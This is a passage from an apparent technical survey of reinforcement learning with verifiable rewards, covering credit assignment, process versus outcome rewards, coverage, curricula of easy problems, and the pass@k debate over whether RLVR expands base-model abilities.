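Another question about credit assignment is how many rollouts are needed to identify good steps, regardless of how much computation that takes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from past attempts that record a reward for every step with learning from attempts that record only the total. They prove that if the data cover the relevant situations well, learning from totals requires more attempts by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

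The method fits a reward for each step by least squares, so that the rewards along each attempt add up to the observed total. If there are n attempts of H steps and R is the set of candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

C measures how well the data cover that policy. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, of how often the policy visits a combination to how often that combination appears in the data.

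Total rewards can provide information about the rewards of single steps because many attempts pass through the same situation and then continue differently. Within one attempt, an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. But if the estimated rewards before the shared situation were wrong by amounts that varied between attempts, the errors couldn't cancel for every combination of beginning and ending.

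For hidden parity on 20 bits, the theorem limits the number of attempts needed but not the computing time. The situation can consist of the input, the position and the running value. If the data come from random choices, C is at most 4, and the logarithm of the number of candidate sets is about 14. The number of attempts needed is therefore polynomial in the number of bits, although the REINFORCE learner in the earlier calculation would need about 10¹² attempts. Least squares still has to find the best of 1,048,576 candidates. Elimination provides a shortcut for parity, but many other classes of functions don't have one.

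Coverage is harder to satisfy for language models. If the situation is the entire text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same situation, so covering the last step requires covering whole attempts. With 20 choices between two options, C can grow from 2 when the situation is just the step number to 2²⁰ when it is the entire text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat each token as an action. Their theorem is therefore most relevant when a short summary, such as a running total, contains everything the later steps need.

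*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound that requires the data to cover the best policy well, but not every policy the learner might consider.

Outcome rewards can be far less informative when the learner has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function. With a reward at each step, about d²/ε² attempts are enough. They also give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many attempts when some fixed set of data could cover every policy well, but each round requires solving a difficult optimization problem, so the guarantee limits the data needed and not the computing time. The algorithm becomes simpler when actions have predictable results, as when a model adds a token to its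 text.

### Turning outcomes into rewards for steps

A trainer can also estimate the value of a step by letting the model finish the problem many times from that point. The step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whichever policy finishes the attempts.

Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it, rather than by the change in that chance, can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the first choice leads to room A or room B. In room A, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, while in room B every action succeeds 90% of the time. A policy that chooses at random succeeds 50% of the time from A, 90% from B and 70% overall. Adding up the chances of success after each step gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the best route through A and 0.9 + 0.9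 = 1.8 for B, so training would favour B even though the best route through A always succeeds. Adding up the changes, called advantages, gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for A and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for B, which correctly favours A.

These estimates provide no signal when the outcomes provide none. In the hidden parity problem, suppose the model makes its first choice and then finishes at random. If any of the remaining 19 bits is a one, randomly including or ignoring it makes the answer correct half the time, whatever the first choice was. The first choice therefore affects the success rate only when all 19 are zeros, which happens in 1 of 524,288 inputs.

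### Process rewards and supervised steps

If a checker can score each step directly, the difficulty with parity disappears. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback for a one-layer transformer that learns a hidden parity by combining bits in pairs. The number of hidden bits, k, is a power of two, so the chain has log₂ k levels.

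| Training | What the model gets feedback on | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a process reward | Each step, given the model's own previous step | 1 |
| Supervised, with the correct earlier steps supplied | Each step, given the correct previous step | 1 |
| Supervised, continuing from the model's own steps | Each step, compared with a fixed correct chain | log₂ k |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | The final answer | No guarantee: the signal shrinks as 2^(−d) |

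The fixed chain is slower because, once the model has made a mistake, the chain's labels may no longer match the correct next step. Suppose the bits are again 1, 0, 1, 1, with all four counting. The correct running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. If the model writes 1, 1, 1, the third step is wrong, but the correct next step from there is 0, since the last bit flips the parity. A process reward that scores each step based on the one before it gives credit for the 0. The fixed chain has a 1 there, so it penalizes a correct operation. With the fixed chain, the model can therefore learn later levels only after it gets the earlier ones right.

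Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training matters less than whether the feedback fits the steps the model wrote. If the process reward uses fixed labels too, reinforcement learning can also become a step-by-step process. Experiments that compare supervised training on full chains with reinforcement learning on final answers change both the method and the feedback, so they can't show which change caused any difference in results.

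The single update is one optimization step, not one rollout. The proof uses exact averages over all inputs, and a built-in mask already determines which level of the chain the transformer reads at each step. Scoring the steps of a hidden parity for the process reward also requires knowing which bits belong to the set, and anyone who knows that could write out the chains instead.

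## What the base model and the training problems must supply

A trainer who rewards only final answers does not have to write out any steps, but the model must produce some correct chains by itself before training can reinforce them. How often it does so depends on its accuracy at each step and the length of the problems.

### How fast success becomes rare

Suppose a model gets each of S steps right with probability q, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. A rollout then succeeds with probability q^S.

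| Steps | Success rate at q = 0.9 | Groups of eight with no success | Success rate at q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% (1 in 3) | 3% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% (1 in 194) | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% (1 in 37,649) | 99.98% | 37% |

On 100-step problems, when each step succeeds with probability q = 0.9, only about one group of eight attempts in 4,700 contains a success, and GRPO gets no signal from the rest. But raising q to 0.95 increases the success rate on the whole problem from 1 in 37,649 to 1 in 169.

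A steady gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tests this explanation on tasks the base model had never solved. After RLVR, the model could solve 22.6% of them, with an average success rate of 60%. A base model that never solves a task in testing may still have a small chance of solving it. With a success rate of 1 in 37,649, a model would fail 1,000 attempts in a row about 97% of the time.

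When the model almost never succeeds on long problems, it can still improve q, for example by learning the steps on shorter ones.

### Two chains and a starting point

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that this can work for a task about following arrows. The input lists the arrows of two separate chains in scrambled order, then gives a starting point. Each chain has n points. For example, the chains might be 4→7→1→6 and 3→8→2→5, and the starting point 7. The model writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain that contains the starting point, here 6.

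If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve this task in one pass for every chain length. The proof represents each move in the five-object problem as arrows from the objects' old places to their new ones, so tracking an object through a list of moves means following a path of arrows. Letting the transformer write a fixed number of steps before it answers doesn't remove this limit.

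A single layer is enough if the model can take as many steps as it needs. Attention finds the arrow that leaves the current point, and the model writes the point at the other end. But a model could also earn almost the full reward by wandering back and forth instead of walking straight to the end, as long as it hardly ever switched chains.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the model learns the direct route if training includes enough easy problems. The base model must already be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward and must have some chance of switching chains. Let c be the share of training problems that start within a fixed number of steps of the end. After training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any point on either chain, including points farther from the end than any starting point in training.

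Without easy problems, the model barely changes until the training time is exponential in n. If every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's distribution over rollouts changes by less than ε until the training time reaches ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n.

To see why, suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random point on either chain. After a jump, it reaches the correct end about half the time. Its success rate from S steps away is therefore about ½ + ½ × 0.8^S, which is 76% for three steps and 50.0007% for 50. The model often succeeds on the long problems, but nearly always by luck, as with hidden parity. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so the delay comes only from the size of the signal, and sampling noise would lengthen it.

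### Harder problems alone, or a mixture

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, in which each variable can depend on several others. They trained models with a reward for the answer and its format, either on hard problems only or on an even mixture of all difficulty levels up to a maximum. The table shows accuracy on new problems at the hardest level.

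| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hardest level 15 | Small model pretrained on easier chains, hardest level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Levels up to 10 (left) or 17 (right) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Training on an easier mixture of problems worked far better than training only on hard problems like those in the test, even when the mixture left out the hardest levels. The models trained only on hard problems had stopped improving, so a longer run would probably not have closed the gap. In another test, both training sets had the same number of levels and the same share of problems at the hardest level. Including simple problems still helped substantially, so greater variety doesn't explain the benefit. However, training only on very simple problems failed.

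The experiment agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the failure is much milder. The theorem predicts almost no change for an exponentially long time, while accuracy in the experiment was 52.9%. A pretrained language model may sometimes solve hard problems for the right reasons, which gives training some correct reasoning to reinforce.

The theory also covers only a one-layer transformer without softmax in its attention. Training changes only the attention weights, which start out treating all points alike, and the model may not write the same point twice in a row. The positive theorem requires every training problem to be either very easy or fairly hard, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their method of proof requires this gap. Training still worked in further experiments without most of these restrictions. The negative theorem applies only to this family of problems, so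 it doesn't show that every task needs easy examples.

### Rare chains in the pretraining data

Easy problems help only if the base model can already sometimes take a correct step. Tsilivis and colleagues study one possible source of this ability, pretraining data in which correct chains are present but rare. In their parity experiments, only a share p of the examples included the running chain. Before reinforcement learning, the transformer wrote a correct chain with probability p and otherwise guessed the answer. At p = 0.25, the value in the runs described earlier, its sampled answers were right 62.5% of the time.

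Greedy decoding doesn't produce these chains when p is low. A chain begins with the first input bit, and so do half of the guesses. At p = 0.25, the first token therefore matches the first bit 62.5% of the time, and greedy decoding picks it. Of the responses that begin this way, 40% continue as a chain and 60% stop, so greedy decoding stops and answers with the first bit, which is right half the time. Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means above 1/3. Transformers trained on various mixtures switched from chance to perfect accuracy at about this value.

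Reinforcement learning can push the model over the threshold. If it trains on its correct responses only, all of the chains remain but only half of the guesses do, so the odds of writing a chain double in each round:

p/(1 − p) → 2p/(1 − p).

If p starts at 0.25, one round raises the share to 40%, which is enough. It takes six rounds if p starts at 1% and 19 if it starts at one in a million. This also explains why the model's responses get longer, because longer responses are more often correct.

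Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for linear predictors. The number of gradient steps needed for pretraining and reinforcement learning together is only polynomial in the number of bits d, as long as p shrinks no faster than some power of 1/d. The theorem uses a reward that checks the whole chain, but the experiments with transformers also worked with a reward that checked only the last token. Most of these steps are in pretraining, where the model has to learn the chain from rare examples. When GRPO started from too early a checkpoint, responses could get longer without becoming accurate.

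The same pattern appeared in multiplication. In some runs, greedy accuracy was near zero after pretraining and rose to 100% with GRPO. Someone who had not sampled from the pretrained model could mistake this for a new ability. But with seven-digit numbers and chains in only 10% of the examples, none of the three pretrained models learned to write correct chains, so GRPO had none to reinforce.

Real language models may draw on more than the examples in the last stage of supervised training. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, with the reasoning included in only 5% of the examples. During GRPO, the model quickly matched and then surpassed the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. By the end, its responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, perhaps because it was using what it had learned in pretraining.

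### Progress through mixed difficulty

A model trained on problems of many lengths can progress from short ones to long ones without anyone ordering them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit curriculum in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They study a one-layer transformer that must track a state through a list of L moves. The model can already apply any single move, so it only has to learn which move to fetch at each step.

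When all problems have the same length, training with a reward for the final answer works for short lists. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the list length L. Supervised training on the steps works for longer lists too.

After dividing by the length of the problem, the signal from problems with L moves is roughly proportional to

q^L (1 − q),

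where q is the accuracy per step. The first factor is the chance of getting every step right, and the second is the room left for improvement. If q were the same at every length, the signals would be:

| Accuracy per step | 5 moves | 15 moves | 45 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 90% | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 99% | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

When the model's accuracy per move, q, is 50%, it learns only from the five-move problems. Once training on those has raised q to 90%, the 15-move problems provide a useful signal and the 45-move problems are beginning to provide one. Huang and colleagues call this progression a relay.

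The relay can stall because q is not the same at every length. Attention has to pick one move out of L, and a longer list contains more wrong moves. If training has given the right move 20 times the weight of each other move, it receives 83% of the attention in a list of five moves but only 37% in a list of 35. Raising its share in the longer list to 83% requires 170 times the weight of each other move, which raises its share in the shorter list to 98%. The model then makes almost no mistakes on short lists, so they provide very little further signal, while the long lists have barely begun to provide any.

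Huang and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the ratio between neighbouring lengths. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, the model soon progresses from one to the next. If the ratio is very large, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time before the model quickly masters it. Very large ratios lengthen the delay by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

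In an experiment close to the theory, a model trained on lists of 5, 15 and 45 moves progressed from one length to the next. When the training lists had either 5 or 35 moves, reward on the 35-move lists stayed near zero for the whole run.

Language models learning to multiply behaved in much the same way. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers alone. When it trained on mixtures with small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one, but with large gaps, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. Schoolbook multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² products of digits, so a gap that looks modest can be large. Going from 4 to 10 digits multiplies the work by about six.

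*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the same kind of jump for single problems, which can go unsolved for many updates and then suddenly become solvable. Until the first success, every reward in the group is zero, so one can't tell from the rewards which problems the model is close to solving.

### Which easy problems help

Problems can be difficult in more than one way, and an easier problem may not require the skill that the hard one does. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a task in which several branches of a graph leave a central point and the model has to find the path from the center to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so ordinary training did not improve it.

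Prakash and Buvanesh tried three methods that might have helped. Two reward each step by its estimated advantage, which is zero for every step if all attempts to finish the problem fail. For one of these, they had a stronger model finish the attempts, which gave a nonzero signal for at least half of the steps. The model being trained still failed, and it often ended up repeating characters or words. The third method, which rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, also failed.

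Adding easier graphs to the training set worked, but only some of them helped:

| Easier graphs added | Result on ten branches of ten points |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Learned |
| Two branches of five points | Not learned: the model often tried only two branches |
| Five branches of two points | Not learned: the model looked up the answer in the list of edges and never went back |
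| All three kinds | Learned |

A trainer who doesn't know which easy problems exercise the right skill can therefore include all of them, provided that some of them do exercise it. The evidence for this comes from one small model on one task.

### Coverage

The theory of exploration has a general way to express how much the base model must already know. Its coverage is how much probability it gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with the coverage coefficient

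C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

taken over all prompts x and responses y. Here π₀ is the base model, and π* is the best policy once a penalty for drifting from the base model is subtracted from the reward. A large C means poor coverage. If a problem has one correct response, the base model writes it once in 37,649 attempts, and π* writes it almost every time, then C is about 37,649. That is also roughly how many attempts the base model needs for one success.

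Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses a learner has to score from the number it has to generate. The first number can be small even without good coverage. A known algorithm needs only about d²/ε² scores, where d is the number of features that describe a response, but nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time.

The second number does depend on coverage. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let β be the weight of the drift penalty. For problems with enough features, any learner that avoids scoring a large share of all possible responses must generate at least on the order of

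min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

responses in the worst case. The proof hides one good response among many. The learner can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes about C attempts. It can also sample from versions of the model with other weights, but hardly any of these make the response likely, and finding one takes exponentially many tries.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that the limit is close to the best possible. It generates many responses but requests a score only when a response differs enough from those it has already scored, so the number of scores doesn't depend on C. The number of generated responses grows polynomially with C.

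The lower bound assumes that the learner can get responses only by sampling from the model and that training changes only a linear last layer. It also applies to a single prompt, so it doesn't rule out a curriculum, where training on other prompts can improve coverage of the hard one. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained their model only on graphs with five branches of five points, it solved about 65% of the graphs with ten branches of ten points, up from none.

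Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the computation needed. In the 100-step example, the whole correct chain has a ratio of 37,649, but each correct step has a ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Foster and colleagues prove that the coverage of single tokens can replace that of whole responses if the best policy has a suitable step-by-step form. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds a similar difference between rewarding only the outcome and checking every token. If a response has 20 tokens with 10 options each and the base model only guesses, the number of reward checks can be on the order of 10²⁰ with an outcome reward, but 20 × 10 with a check after every token.

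Average next-token loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose model A gives the correct response a probability of 0.2 on each of ten problems, while model B gives it 0.9 on nine of them and 0.0001 on the tenth. Model B has the lower average loss (1.02 compared with 1.61), but with 50 attempts at each problem, model A will almost certainly solve all ten and model B will usually solve nine. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when picking the best of N responses. In the paper's experiment on a graph task, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss was still improving. The paper also proves that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that the resulting coverage, unlike the total loss, need not get worse as responses get longer.

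### Learning to turn back

A base model may know every possible step and still search badly. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares how imitation and RLVR change such a model's search for a target in a graph. The graph has a fork with W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch contains K places where L parallel edges join the same two points. The base model knows the graph and follows a random edge from each point.

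Supervised training on shortest paths teaches the model to keep going forward. These paths never turn back, so the model still moves at random when it faces backward. After it enters a wrong branch, it runs to the end and has to backtrack. With L = 5, it gets back past one set of parallel edges with probability 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. Otherwise it turns around and runs to the dead end again. With 15 such sets in a row, it gets out about once in seven trillion tries.

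RLVR trains the model on paths it generates itself, including those in the wrong branches. The model learns to keep going forward until it reaches a dead end, then back until it reaches the fork. The expected search time grows as W·K, compared with roughly W·L^K after imitation. With W = K = 15 and L = 5, the RLVR-trained model needed about 900 steps.

Imitation even made the search slower than it was before training. By a standard formula for random walks, the base model would need about 50,000 steps on this graph.

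The proof relies on a reward that penalizes length. Each rollout continues until it reaches the target, so rewards differ only because of length. The result is therefore about making a search efficient rather than finding a first success. The proof also assumes that training uses only the signs of exact gradients and that the model sees only its latest move.

Supervised training can teach the same skill from better data. Wei and Kim prove that a base model trained on the RLVR model's own search records also needs time of order WK. This fits Ma and Sojoudi's earlier result, in which a transformer learned to search from chains that showed the dead ends. RLVR's advantage here is that it produces such records without a teacher.

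### What must be there before training starts

The base model needs usable skills before reinforcement learning starts. In Huang and colleagues' work, it can already apply every move, and in Wei and Kim's, it has already learned the whole graph. In the seven-digit multiplication runs, the base model lacks the skill it needs. A final-answer reward can teach a model when to use a step and make the step more reliable, but it can't reinforce a step that the model never takes.

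The model also needs some rollouts that succeed for the right reasons. On long two-chain problems, half of the rollouts succeed, but the model learns almost nothing from them. In the example from Barzilai and colleagues in which a correct step has a task-advantage ratio below 1, the model even learns the wrong steps from its successes.

A model can fail a problem every time and still have many of the skills it requires. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) examines 98 mathematics problems that a model had always failed. It uses verified solutions to extract "blueprints" of the operations each problem requires and how they fit together. When the prompt included guidance based on these blueprints, the model solved 78 of the problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. The guidance gives away part of the solution, but the model could evidently carry out many of the steps once the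 prompt indicated which ones to use.

Finally, the training problems need to progress from easy to hard without large gaps, and to include the skills that the harder problems require. The evidence for this comes mostly from tasks that a trainer can make harder by adding digits, equations or branches. Huang and colleagues point out that real problems may be hard for other reasons, such as a rarely used skill or an unfamiliar subject. If a proof depends on an idea that no easier problem uses, training on gradually longer problems will not lead the model to it.

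## Whether RLVR takes models beyond their base model

RLVR reinforces what a model already sometimes writes. Critics therefore describe it as "sharpening", meaning that the trained model more reliably finds solutions its base model could already find. Others argue that the trained model can do things its base model cannot.

"Beyond the base model" can mean four things. RLVR may make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, let it combine known skills in new ways, give it a basic skill it lacked, or improve it in domains where it had no RLVR training. Most of the experiments concern reliability and new combinations.

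### Counting solved problems with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Since nobody knows p exactly, an evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator

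1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all such choices that include at least one correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting c/n = 0.25 into the first formula would give 43.75%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

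Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.01. The trained model solves eight of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 8 | 8% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 161 | just over 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is far better when a user wants a single answer, but the base model is better when the user can check 256 answers and needs only one to be right.

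### "Never" needs a budget

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the trained model in the example would eventually solve the last two problems. Even a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write any given ten-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. If unlimited attempts were allowed, no training could take a model beyond its base, so the claim is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

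The sampling settings matter too. At each step, Yue and colleagues sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, which makes some solutions impossible to generate.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate how high the true success rate could still be after a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This limit is 4.6% after 64 failures, 1.2% after 256, and 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700, after 8,192.

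### The evidence for sharpening

Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, mostly on school and competition mathematics. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions.

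They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

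On new problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. The total loss was 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models had missed. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its base model had missed only one of them.

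Distillation trains a model on chains of thought written by a stronger model. Unlike models trained with RLVR, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved a much larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new patterns of reasoning, which current RLVR does not.

They also argue that the base model would readily write the trained model's responses, because it gave them low perplexity. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the tokens become less likely. This is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems. It comes from two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average per token, so a long response can have low perplexity and still be very unlikely as a whole. For example, a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹.

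The losses to the base model at high k also depend on the training method. Three of the five other algorithms tested matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems at 256 attempts. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, though the base model still ended ahead.

The study controls for what the base model had already learned only by sampling from it. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the pretraining data contained, and the AIME 2024 problems were public months before Qwen2.5 came out. Some of the base model's rare successes might therefore come from memorization. Memorization explains the programming results less well, because many of those problems were newer and the curves crossed there too.

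### Problems gained and problems lost

Wu and colleagues compared the solved problems one by one and allowed more attempts per problem, with 4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 in other subjects. The table covers mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
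| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1/n, and it gets two separate runs of n attempts, there is a 47% chance that it will solve the problem in one run but not the other. But such noise should produce gains as often as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. For the larger models, the numbers of gains and losses are closer to equal.

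The five starting models had already learned from written chains of thought, four through distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and the fifth through a similar process. All five solved most of the benchmark questions before RLVR began, so fewer were left to gain. These counts therefore can't show how much RLVR would add to a model that hadn't learned from such chains.

### Why training loses solutions

Sharpening in its ideal form would lose nothing. Wu and colleagues prove this for a single problem with rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty for drifting from the base model. If c is the base model's success rate and β sets the weight of the reward, the best policy succeeds with probability

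e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c).

It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. For example, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% makes each correct response 90 times as likely. Because the factor is at least 1, pass@k cannot fall at any k.

In practice, training changes weights that all problems share, using a few rollouts per problem. An update that helps with many problems can make a rare solution to another problem less likely. In the experiments in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had already mastered while their average reward rose. Qwen models mostly avoided this.

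A model's wording can become more random while its final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options. In a ProRL model, next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Yue and colleagues similarly found that sampling the trained model more randomly recovered only part of the lost coverage.

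Whether training reduces the share of problems a model can solve within many attempts depends partly on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and separately with supervised training. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 55.1% for the DAPO model and 66.9% for the supervised model. With one attempt, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%.

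### Right answers from wrong chains

A model given thousands of attempts can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and nearly all of them within 8,192.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. The paper argues that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k hides this.

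The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. In the example with ten problems, suppose only one in ten of the base model's correct answers comes from a sound chain of thought. If we count only those answers, the base model's success rate per attempt is 0.001, and its score at 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. If the trained model's chains are all sound, its score stays at 80%.

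Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the chains for the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems whose answers the base model could occasionally guess without any working. Of the six remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model had a correct chain for five and the trained model for four. Programming provides a further check, because a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

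These checks show that luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on those problems, though the AIME numbers are tiny. They are compatible with Wen and colleagues' claim, because RLVR can raise the share of sound chains even if the base model occasionally writes one. But checking chains at large k is hard to automate. A judge that wrongly accepts one flawed chain in 1,000 could credit the model with solving a problem when none of its chains is sound, just as a lucky guess can.

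### Longer training

Another reply is that most RLVR runs are too short. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. To keep the model exploring, ProRL penalized drift from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a newer version of the model being trained. ProRL concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve.

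Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this with more attempts per problem. On a set of dice problems, the starting model solved none within four attempts, while ProRL solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32. Testing with only four attempts would have suggested that ProRL had gained a new ability, but the starting model also solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts. The practical difference is still large, since 8,192 attempts is 256 times as many as 32.

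ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried on three other tasks: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning task with boxes, and coloring graphs with 20 points. These are the study's best evidence for expansion, though more attempts could in principle close the gap. On other tasks, the starting model overtook ProRL. For example, when counting the legs of a list of animals, ProRL got 28% right on the first attempt and the starting model got 4%, but within 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% while the starting model reached 40%.

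### Combining known skills

Experiments with invented tasks give more control over what a model has been trained on. Suppose f reverses a string and g drops its first letter, so that f(g(abcd)) is dcb. A model may compute f and g perfectly without ever having had to apply one to the result of the other.

In 2025, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used functions of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. There are 24 basic functions, which experimenters can nest to any depth (*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, 2026). Because experimenters define the functions, they know which combinations the model has practised. Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect, so the additional practice alone doesn't explain the result.

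*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. The task was to chain together small calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), using each result in the next calculation. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. Its performance on these longer chains improved substantially when the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. When that training had included only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation.

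*Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) points to a possible reason. It tests models on 512 new problems that involve four string functions in a row.

| Training | All 21 functions | 11 functions that keep the string's length |
|---|---|---|
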